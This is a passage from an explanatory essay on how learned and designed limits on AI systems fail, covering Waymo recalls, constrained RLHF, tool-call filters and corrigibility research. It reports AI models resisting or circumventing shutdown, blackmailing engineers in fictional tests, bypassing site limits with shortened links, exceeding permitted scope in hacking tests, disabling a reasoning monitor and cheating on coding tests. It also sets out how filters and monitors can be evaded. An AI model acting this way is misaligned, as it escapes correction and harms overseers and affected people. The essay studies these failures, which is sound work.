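Waymo's recalls show more about how limits fail. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Waymo described one failure in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, it changed how its software predicted other road users' intentions. Afterward, cars that had stopped for a bus sometimes drove on too soon because the software calculated that the cars were in the bus's way.

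Both rules were sensible, and the older one had not caused this problem until the predictions changed. Waymo's fix prioritized staying stopped for the bus over keeping out of its way. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this behavior. A year later, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had failed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

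Other recalls have concerned hazards that the cars mishandled. NHTSA (2026) describes one that covered software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. Another came after cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026. On one day in the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones that closed a lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed this to software that put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. Waymo updated the software and began returning its cars to freeways on June 25.

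According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California, on November 5, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. It also issued two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway closures, but it was still working on a remedy in late November.

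A closed lane is a difficult limit for a checker to enforce. Braking distance follows from physics, but a car can keep a safe distance from every cone and still be in the closed lane. To reject the path, the checker has to recognize that the cones close the lane. Waymo's recall reports do not distinguish the learned driver from the checker, so it is unclear whether the checker missed the closures, gave them too little weight or did not check for them. Even with a separate checker, the system entered closed lanes repeatedly, including after a fix.

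The freeway ban doesn't depend on the cars recognizing cones, because the company only has to keep them off freeways. People imposed it from outside the driving software, and it applies to the whole fleet whatever the models have learned. It is also blunt, since it rules out every driverless freeway trip, even when no lane is closed.

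## How well do language models keep limits they were trained to keep?

Language models usually keep a trained limit in situations that resemble their training, and keep it less reliably elsewhere. In one experiment, constrained training cut a chatbot's harmful answers from about half to one in forty, but the method relied on a second trained model to recognize harm. When language models act through software, such as a web browser or an email account, developers also add external restrictions, which are much harder to write than a rule about a staircase.

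### Separate scores for help and harm

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast collection of text. Developers then usually train it on human preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the responses people prefer. Under the usual formula, a response that scores two points more than another should win 88 percent of comparisons. The language model then trains as an agent whose state is the text so far, whose action is the next token and whose reward is the reward model's score. Developers also subtract a penalty from that reward for drifting too far from the original model.

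*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) treated chatbot training as a constrained problem and scored helpfulness and harm separately, because with a single score people have to weigh one against the other in every comparison. In the paper's example, someone asks how to become a serial killer, and a complete answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer.

Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked answers to the same prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels trained a cost model, C, which gives harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. Separating the questions made the crowdworkers more consistent. They agreed with each other 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 67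 percent on safety, compared with 62 percent when they gave one overall preference.

The researchers first wrote the limit as a hard constraint, with C at or below zero for every response to every prompt. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, they settled for a limit on the average:

maximize the average of R, subject to the average of C ≤ −d

The number d controls how likely the model is to respond harmfully. Training works much as it did for the two-speed robot, with a Lagrange multiplier that rises when the average cost is too high.

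This average can meet the limit despite a bad response, just as a robot's average can despite a bad run. With d = 1, nine responses at −2 and one at +8 average −1, which satisfies the limit. In principle, a model could offset the harmful response by answering innocent questions more cautiously, since that also lowers the average.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot far weaker than today's, in three rounds. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still drew out harmful answers, and added those prompts to the training. Crowdworkers judged 53.08 percent of the original model's test responses harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of the final model's. In ratings by human judges, the model's Elo score, a scale also used in chess, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. These gains correspond to winning about 89 and 80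 percent of comparisons with the original. Since the final model was also more helpful, it did not keep its limit by refusing everything, whereas the six-legged robots kept theirs by hardly moving.

The adjustable multiplier seems to have helped. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even the best ones, 1 and 2, did worse than the multiplier when GPT-4 judged the responses.

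The test prompts covered the same 14 categories of harm as the training labels, and some came from the same rounds of attacks. The result is good evidence that the model learned to avoid familiar kinds of harm in single exchanges, but it provides little evidence about long conversations or new kinds of harm. At a rate of 2.45 percent, the model would give 24,500 harmful answers to a million such prompts. Dai and colleagues recommended adding checks before and after the model responds.

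### A cost that training can exploit

In the robot simulators, a program counted every collision. Nobody can count the harm in a paragraph that way, so the cost model has to estimate it. On test data, the cost models that Dai and colleagues used had these accuracies:

| Training round | Picks the more harmful of two responses | Correctly labels a response safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 96% |
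| 2 | 76% | 85% |
| 3 | 74% | 86% |

Labeling accuracy fell in the second round, when the researchers began adding prompts from their attacks. Harder cases probably explain part of the drop.

An error rate of 14 percent matters more here than in an ordinary measuring instrument, because training searches for responses that score well. Suppose a language model can give 20 harmful answers to a dangerous request, and the cost model flags 19 of them. Training discourages those 19 and leaves the last one, which scores as both helpful and harmless. The language model could then give that harmful answer every time, even though the cost model is right about 95 percent of the answers. The Lagrange multiplier cannot correct this, because it responds to the measured cost, which is low. New human labels can correct it if people see enough of the responses that the cost model gets wrong.

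Reward models have the same weakness. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges to provide the labels for training a second reward model. As training raised the second model's score, the gold-standard score eventually fell. With human judges, the same process can produce answers that are too long, or that include invented details because they sound expert.

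Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, responded by putting a limit on the reward. They trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the wording of its reply matched a real one, and another measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. A third measure, an average of other statistics on the quality and variety of the text, stood in for human judgment. When they trained the model to maximize either score alone, the third measure rose and then fell. They called the score at which it began to fall the proxy point.

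In their most successful method, the goal was to stay close to the original model, and each score had to equal its proxy point. The multiplier for a score could be positive or negative, so training pushed the score up when it was too low and down when it was too high. Over five seeds, this method did better on the third measure than ordinary training and stayed more stable when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10 percent too high or too low made the results worse. So did finding each proxy point separately, because the two scores were correlated.

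This comes close to an agent that stops short of the maximum, but people still had to find the stopping point. Moskovitz and colleagues first found it by comparing several training runs using the measure they trusted, then developed a search that adjusts the targets during a single run. They acknowledged that every version needs some access to the true evaluation. Their test was small, with two scores and no human judges. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a reward model built from a large language model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends checking any model trained this way against human judgments and hostile prompts not used in training.

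Later researchers have changed many parts of Safe RLHF. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that take images as well as text, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. The method in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) handles several limits, each with its own multiplier, and is meant to ensure that the final model satisfies them all, rather than an average over training.

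*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other variants. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model writes. A high-confidence guarantee protects against an unlucky sample of responses, but if a cost model measures the harm, the guarantee cannot protect against a kind of harm that the cost model consistently misses.

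### Examples of good conduct, with and without reasons

Much of the recent evidence on whether trained limits carry over to new situations comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its researchers found that models from several companies sometimes seriously misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this largely to a gap in training. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations, but in the dilemmas the model acted on its own using software tools. A limit that worked in conversation failed to carry over, much as the insulin agents' limits did with new patients.

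Kutasov and colleagues compared several sets of training examples, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model then misbehaved, averaged over three kinds of dilemma.

| Added training examples | Amount of text | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which an AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which an AI behaves well and discusses its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
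| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which an AI advises a person facing a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The second and third rows differ strikingly, even though the AI resisted temptation in every example in both. To produce the better set, the researchers had the model write its responses with extra instructions about openness and respect for rules. They removed those instructions before training, which left only the better reasoning in the examples.

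The advice conversations were much less like the test, because a person faced the dilemma and the AI only talked. Training on them still worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about similar dilemmas. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit for misbehavior in a wider range of situations. Training on dilemmas like the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehavior on such audits.

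After a model is trained directly on a test, a good score no longer shows much about how the model behaves elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the fictional test after training on similar cases. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such cases. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

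The quality of the examples mattered as much as their subject. Claude revised each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how the model should behave and why. Without that revision, the rate of misbehavior was 19 percent, only slightly better than with no added training. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the texts did not describe the test. In further experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

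Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models given identical training on good behavior can end up with different values if they were first trained on different statements of principles. The office couriers present a similar problem, because their detour might mean either that the stairs are off limits or that they like the coffee machine. Examples of good behavior often fit more than one rule, and an explanation can help a model learn the intended one.

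The evidence that reasons help is fairly strong for these models and tests, but it comes from one company. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work, and they caution that the methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. After Anthropic reported substantial progress on the original blackmail test, follow-up case studies on its alignment blog described other failures, including agents that altered records or hid a change to a program.

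### Working around a restriction

Trained limits have also failed outside fictional tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form and getting around a restriction on access to data. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

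The company found and chose to publish these examples, so they do not give a failure rate. Other reports give counts, which depend heavily on what the model was doing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that a model went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs of a government hacking test, with effects on real people and organizations. The testers had given it internet access, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four cases of unauthorized access to outside systems and nothing else as serious. Four in 481 million understates the risk when a model has the opportunity to gain such access, because most of those transcripts gave it none.

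In those four cases, a human-designed limit failed first. The model's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but someone had misconfigured the test and the connection was live. The model then tended to disregard or misread signs that the systems were real, and Anthropic also found that it was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of the task. Disregarding or misreading those signs resembles the trouble that Waymo's cars had with closed lanes. A model may have learned not to attack real systems and still attack one because it mistakes it for a simulated one. More training against attacking real systems would not necessarily make the model better at telling the two apart.

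Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the cases on real websites. Like California's freeway ban, the cutoff works whether or not the model recognizes the danger. It is also just as blunt, because Anthropic can no longer use these evaluations to see how the model handles the live web.

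### Checking each tool call

A language model acts by writing tool calls, which are requests that other software carries out, such as "send this email" or "open this page". That software can check each request first, so it is a natural place for a safety filter. Fixed rules might let an agent read files but not delete them, limit it to a list of approved websites, or hold any payment over $50 until a person approves it. Neither the agent's training nor its instructions change these rules.

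A learned filter can also check each request. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

The classifier's usefulness depends on how many escape attempts it misses and how many ordinary tasks it ends by mistake. Suppose an agent tries to escape in one task out of 10,000, and the classifier catches every attempt but also flags one ordinary task in 1,000. Out of 100,000 tasks, it would stop about 10 real attempts and 100 harmless tasks. That many mistaken stops may be acceptable in a test laboratory, but less so for a company whose agent handles customers' orders.

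Incident reports cannot show whether such filters work better than trained limits. To test that, researchers would have to give the same model the same tasks with the filter on and off. They would have to count finished tasks as well as broken rules, because an agent with no permissions would break no rules.

Rules are harder to write for an AI agent than for the robot. The robot can only fall down the stairs by crossing their edge, so its owners can prevent every fall with one formula for braking distance. Suppose the delivery company gives an AI agent access to its office software and wants to keep customers' addresses inside the company. It can block emails to outsiders, but the agent could also put an address in a web form, a shared calendar or the name of an uploaded file. Each route needs its own rule, and new software may add more routes. Anthropic found that, on real websites, the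 model sometimes used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching pages. Shortened links can get past a rule that checks web addresses because they don't show where they lead.

The same tool call can also be harmless or disastrous depending on facts that are not in the call. "Delete report.txt" might remove a spare copy or the only one. A braking filter can measure the distance to the edge, but a filter on tool calls would have to find out whether another copy exists. For some actions, the missing fact is what the user wanted. One user may have asked for a form to be submitted, while another would never have allowed it.

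An agent can also combine several permitted calls to produce a forbidden result. For example, it may read the customer list and post on the company's public page, but it may not post the list's contents. The filter could track what the agent has read, much as the water tank's shield tracks how long the valve has been closed. It could then block every outgoing message after the agent opens a customer's record. This would stop addresses from leaking that way, but it would also stop the agent from telling a customer that a parcel was late.

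The tank's shield could work out the consequences of every action because its model allowed for everything the water might do, but nobody has such a model of the internet. The easiest digital limits to state completely are therefore coarse ones, such as having no connection at all. Anthropic's test environment, or sandbox, is meant to be a boundary of this kind. In a review of recent internal evaluations, the company found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach off-limits resources outside. It did find cases where people had set up the sandbox wrongly and models had made use of the mistake, but none of these led to a break-in on an outside system.

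## Does this evidence carry over to accepting correction and shutdown?

Only part of this evidence carries over. The experiments with robots and simulators support keeping the power to stop an agent outside the agent's control. They give much less guidance about an agent that could influence the people who hold that power, because almost none of the agents tested could do this.

Someone who wants to build corrigibility in, instead of leaving it to training, could argue from those experiments as follows:

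1. A limit that an agent learns from penalties works like a price, so the agent will exceed it when the reward is high enough.
2. An agent that trains behind a filter may learn nothing about the limit.
3. A filter outside the agent enforces the limit whatever the agent has learned, provided that its model and sensors are right.
4. Accepting shutdown is the same kind of limit as staying off the stairs.
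5. People should therefore build acceptance of shutdown in and not count on training to produce it.

The experiments support the first three premises, with exceptions. Many constrained agents finished close to their budgets, and a humanoid robot kept avoiding obstacles after its builders removed the filter it had trained with. The conclusion also depends on the fourth premise, which few experiments have tested directly.

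### Ignoring an order, or preventing it

Suppose an agent gets 50 points for finishing a job, and someone orders it to shut down before it starts. Obeying earns nothing. If the designers set a 30-point penalty for ignoring the order, the agent still gains 20 points by doing the job, so its best policy is to disobey. If the penalty is 60 points, disobeying loses 10 points, and the best policy is to obey. So far, this penalty works like the one for falling down the stairs.

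Suppose the agent can disable the shutdown button beforehand, but loses 10 points because doing so takes time. No order arrives, so the penalty never applies and the agent keeps 40 points. That is more than it would get by obeying the order or by ignoring it at either penalty, and raising the penalty to 6,000 would not change this.

If the order comes only with probability q, an agent that leaves the button alone and obeys earns 50 × (1 − q) on average. Disabling the button then earns more whenever q is above one in five, so the incentive is strongest where people use the button most. An adjustable penalty would not help either. An agent with a disabled button never ignores an order, so the training program records no violation that would raise the penalty.

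Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, built a similar choice into a small simulated world. To reach a goal worth 32 points, an agent had to cross two tiles, each of which had a 90 percent chance of triggering a shutdown. One tile represented authorized orders, which most of the agents could refuse, and the other represented unauthorized interference. Buttons elsewhere switched the tiles off. Hudson trained each type of agent 64 times.

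Ordinary agents usually refused the authorized order, accepting it in only 6 to 8 percent of runs. When Hudson removed the option to refuse, the agents detoured to push a button that apparently switches off authorized orders. They did this in 62.5 percent of runs with both tiles working and in 79.7 percent with the unauthorized tile already off. They almost never shut down. The agents did not have to discover this behavior, because their initial training had included trips to the buttons, but further training on the reward did not remove it.

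Designers could penalize pushing the button as well. Hudson objects that this works only if designers can list every way of blocking an order, and an agent may notice one they missed. Rewarding the agent for shutting down could instead lead it to provoke an order, which would be the best policy in the example above if obeying earned 60 points.

### How shutdown differs from a staircase

A staircase stays where it is whatever a robot learns, but a person with a stop button may believe a misleading report, and an agent with access to the right computer may be able to edit its own filter. This difference strengthens the case against relying on penalties, since an agent can sometimes get more reward by evading a penalty than by incurring it. It also weakens the evidence for filters, because a filter that prevented every violation when the agent could not alter it might still fail when the agent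 could. Designers can make the two cases comparable again by keeping the filter out of the agent's reach, which is easy with a wheeled robot and much harder with a software agent that administers the computers it runs on.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that even a benevolent goal would not remove the incentive to resist correction. An agent that is certain of its goal and sees no value in being corrected would treat the chance of a human override as a disadvantage. If its goal is human welfare, it has no reason to kill anyone, but it may still have a reason to manage the few people who can override it. The argument is theoretical, and Clark acknowledges disagreement about how many real systems are so certain of their goals. Clark also accepts that deferring to people can be the better choice for an agent that is unsure of its goals.

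Researchers also disagree about what a corrigible agent may do, so there is no agreed safe set for a shield to protect. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, includes a rule that the agent must not cause its own shutdown. Thorstad drops that rule, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe arguably ought to encourage people to stop it. An agent that urges its operators to shut it down would break Nayebi's rule but satisfy Thorstad's definition. Constrained training has the same problem, because someone must define what counts as a cost. Learning still has a slight advantage, since people can judge examples of manipulation without a formula for it.

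Shields also work best where the danger is easy to model. Designed limits suit the act of stopping very well, because a relay that cuts power to the motors when someone presses a button needs no model of the agent. Predicting whether a message will mislead the person at the button is harder, because no model of how a person reads a progress report is as complete as the model of the water tank. To keep the agent honest with its overseer, designers have little choice but to use learning somewhere, in the agent or in whatever checks it.

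### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) says that installing a kill switch is "no technical challenge" and that the difficulty is training an agent not to avoid it. Orseau and Armstrong had studied this problem a year earlier in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, presented their work in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) as a new approach to corrigibility.

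Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is working outside when it does, someone has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Counting only those rewards, the outdoor job is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The interruptions have unintentionally distorted what it learned, since its owners still prefer it to fetch boxes.

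Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's actions, much like a shield's. Whether this distorts learning depends on how the agent estimates the value of an action. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, move their estimates toward different targets:

Q-learning: reward + γ × the value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × the value of the next action actually taken

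When an operator forces the agent's next action, Sarsa includes that action in its value estimate, but Q-learning does not. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can stay where it gets a reward of 0.9 per step or move to a place where it gets 1 per step but operators interrupt it at least half the time. With γ = 0.5, staying is worth 1.8, while moving is worth 2 without interruptions and at most 1.75 with them. Q-learning learns to move, as it would if nobody ever interrupted, while Sarsa learns to stay away from the operators. A small change to Sarsa fixes this by replacing the forced action in the estimate with one drawn from the agent's own policy.

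The proofs for these two algorithms assume a finite number of situations, each reachable from any other, and an agent that keeps exploring all of them. To allow that exploration, pressing the button must sometimes fail to interrupt the agent, although the chance of failure shrinks toward zero. That would be hard to accept for a robot near people. Orseau and Armstrong also say it is unclear whether policy-search methods can easily gain the same property. These methods include PPO, which trained many of the constrained agents described earlier.

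An agent that learns nothing from a shield's overrides has no learned reason to avoid them. This is usually seen as a weakness of shields, but it can be useful when the goal is for the agent to accept correction and shutdown. Penalizing the agent for each override gives it a reason to avoid overrides. This is harmless if it can avoid them only by behaving safely, but if it could disable the shield, the penalty would give it an incentive to do so.

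Hudson points out that this approach leaves the agent and its shutdown signals out of the world the agent reasons about. An agent that plans as if nobody will interrupt it also has no reason to protect its shutdown button, so it might drive over the button's cable if that is the shortest route.

### Rewards designed around shutdown

Nayebi proved that no single reward, summed over time and maximized, can meet all the requirements of corrigibility in every environment of a certain kind. These environments contain an off action, after which the agent earns nothing, and a way for the agent to rewrite its own reward. Suppose an agent can earn at most 10 points a step without rewriting its reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Its return is then at most 100, and shutting down earns zero. If rewriting the reward yields more than 20 points a step forever, the return is over 200, so the best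 policy is to refuse shutdown and rewrite the reward. The theorem assumes that the environment contains both incentives, so it does not show that every agent faces them, or that training would find the best policy.

Nayebi's alternative has five scores. One gives the agent a point for waiting for a person's approval and subtracts a point for acting alone or turning itself off. Three others cover keeping the off switch working, telling the truth and avoiding side effects, and the score for the task ranks last. The weights are far enough apart that the lower-ranked scores together can never outweigh a higher-ranked one.

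Suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task score runs from −1 to 1. Waiting instead of acting alone gains 20 points. It loses at most 12 points for truthfulness, 5 for side effects and 2 for the task, or 19 in total, so waiting always scores higher. Acting alone is still penalized rather than forbidden, but Nayebi has capped the task score, so no task can make up for the penalty.

The scores have to be accurate, and in practice networks would have to learn them. Nayebi bounds the chance that an imperfect agent breaks a safety rule in a single round. With the weights above and a smallest side-effect penalty of half a point, errors of just 0.01 in the agent's total score and 0.01 in its planning give a bound of 16 percent. Wider gaps between the weights would lower the bound. For agents that plan over many rounds, the proof also requires the gaps to outweigh all later rewards.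 Raising the weight on waiting cannot achieve this once γ reaches one half, and Hudson's ordinary agents used a γ of 0.95. Nayebi suggests capping rewards more tightly in such cases.

Nayebi shows with a simple example that even a perfectly corrigible agent can do harm if its overseer approves everything. Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent an attacker might have modified, whether that agent will ever break the rules, but checking whether it does so within a fixed number of steps is feasible.

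Hudson's corrigibility transformation changes an existing goal instead of adding new ones. It first lets the agent refuse any order at no cost, which makes it pointless to spend anything on disabling the button. It then pays the agent, at the moment it chooses an action, according to this rule:

new reward = what the action would be worth if the agent refused all orders + a small bonus if it accepts them

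The agent maximizes only this immediate reward. The table shows the rule applied to the shutdown example, with a bonus of 1 and an order that is certain to come.

| Choice | Original value | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button, refuse the order | 50 | 50 |
| Leave the button, accept the order | 0 | 51 |
| Disable the button, refuse orders | 40 | 40 |
| Disable the button, accept orders | 40 | 41 |

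The agent's best choice is now to leave the button alone and accept the order. Nayebi's theorem does not rule this out, because it covers agents that add up future rewards, and this agent considers only its current reward. Its long-term planning comes from the estimate of each action's value. Hudson proved that the change does not reduce performance before an order arrives.

In the simulated world, the transformed agents accepted the authorized shutdown in 89 and 92 percent of runs, which is nearly every run in which they received one. But the method relies on a trained network's estimates. It also leaves an agent indifferent between disabling the button and leaving it alone when disabling it carries no penalty, so Hudson advises adding at least a small one. The method does not prevent an agent from blocking an order by accident.

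Thorstad describes another approach, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley and colleagues. They train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. For such an agent, spending 10 points to disable the button makes a run of any given length worse, and the prospect of a longer run counts for nothing. The training rewards agents for choosing evenly among the possible lengths, measured by

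neutrality = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the probability of each length. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. In simulated grids where agents collected coins, the trained agents came close to the maximum for neutrality. They also collected nearly as many coins as possible for the length of each run.

Thorstad objects that an agent can do perfectly on this measure of success while giving up reward. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers ten. A neutral agent picks each equally often, so it gets a perfect score but averages 5.5 coins, while an ordinary agent takes the long run and collects ten. The objection is strongest for agents that control how long they work and matters less for a delivery robot whose owners set its hours. Hudson raises a different problem, that a neutral agent may treat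 a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were certain.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses making shutdown the agent's main goal. The agent would run inside a weak enclosure with an off switch just outside it. If it were too weak to get out, it would pursue its secondary goal of being useful, but if it were capable enough to be dangerous, it would break out and switch itself off. Conitzer lists many ways this could go wrong. For example, the agent might cause great damage to make sure it stays off, or its owners might restart it in a stronger enclosure.

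### Is resistance the likely outcome?

These designs are worth their drawbacks only if ordinary training tends to produce agents that resist shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) offer a theorem to that effect in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider an agent in a situation unlike anything in its training, where it can shut down or go on to places it has never seen. Its training is consistent with many possible goals, which value those places differently.

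Suppose one such goal gives 50 points for shutting down, which can happen only once, and 1 point for each visit to a place the agent can keep returning to. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, endless visits are worth about 10 points, so the agent shuts down. If the two values are swapped, shutting down is worth 1 point and the visits about 500, so the agent keeps running. Both goals fit the training equally well. With more places to return to, each goal that favors shutdown has more swapped versions that favor staying on. If every goal that fits is equally likely, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

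Thorstad rejects that last condition. Someone who has learned not to steal a garden snake will not steal an albino one either, and trained models also apply what they have learned to similar cases. The insulin agents and the language models in fictional dilemmas show that this can fail badly, but their training did not appear to leave every new case to chance. The theorem is a good reason to test agents in new situations, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how often they will resist correction or shutdown.

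Thorstad also argues that a request to shut down gives an agent new information. Suppose an agent expects to gain 50 points by continuing, but people ask it to stop only when something looks wrong. In nine out of ten such cases, continuing would lose it 100 points. After the request, continuing is worth 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 100, or −85, so the agent should stop. This argument works if the agent's goal includes the harm that worries people. A delivery robot whose reward leaves out injuries would still expect 50 points after the request. Thorstad replies that those who expect catastrophe must show that agents will care so little about people, and existing arguments mostly assume it.

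### Language models told to stop

Thorstad reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen language models worked through math problems. Partway through, the models were told that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Other researchers eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to shut down. Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions and a single unusual model.

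Newer models do much better when they can check who is giving the order. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown orders into records of coding and other computer tasks and asked seven models to continue. The models could use a tool to verify the order's digital signature. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 percent of the time in the three settings. The table covers the setting with the 3.6 percent rate. Its last column shows how often a model stopped because of a fake order planted by the researchers in a file or query result.

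| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped for a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

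Without signatures, Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of real orders and almost every fake one, while Gemini obeyed most of both. Training cannot teach a model to tell real orders from fake ones if nothing in its input separates them. The human-designed signature tool supplied that missing information, and Fable 5's failures on real orders fell to zero. The learned and designed parts depended on each other in this case.

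Without signatures, most models that kept going continued the task without refusing or asking for a delay, so not every failure to stop was defiance. But some verified an order and still carried on, saying they wanted to finish the work.

These tests measure whether a model will stop when told to, but not whether it would prevent the order from being given, which was the agent's best choice in the shutdown example. Hudson tested that with three other language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. The models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor that read their reasoning would shut them down if they planned to cheat. When told they could disable the monitor, the models did so 73 percent of the time. When the instructions described the transformed goal instead, the rate fell to 1 percent. The models still tried to cheat in about nine cases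 out of ten, so the new instructions made them more likely to accept shutdown but did not make them more honest about the task.

### Could training make corrigibility grow?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that corrigibility may reinforce itself. In his view, an agent trained to do what its overseer wants at each moment would let itself be switched off when the overseer wanted that. It would not need to understand human values in depth, because predicting that people object to being misled is easier than working out how to mislead them. A roughly corrigible agent would also help people find and correct its remaining faults, and would build successors that do the same, so a small initial error would shrink over time.

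Suppose an agent has ten faults and reports each with a probability of 0.8. After one round of repairs, two remain on average, and after another round, fewer than one. This works if the faults don't affect the reporting. If one fault is a tendency to hide faults from the overseer, the overseer may never repair it. Critics add that nobody has a reliable measure of corrigibility, so training can reward only what looks corrigible to the people or models doing the scoring. The chatbot experiments showed how a policy can learn to exploit errors in a score. Some who agree that corrigibility can reinforce itself also doubt that it would emerge from training on people's immediate preferences, and think designers would have to aim for it directly. Christiano himself grants that learned corrigibility doesn't protect well enough against failures in unfamiliar situations.

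No experiment described here has tested this idea over several generations of agents. Such a test would have each generation help correct the next and check whether hidden faults planted by the researchers became rarer. Some good conduct in Claude models lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is encouraging but doesn't show that such conduct would grow.

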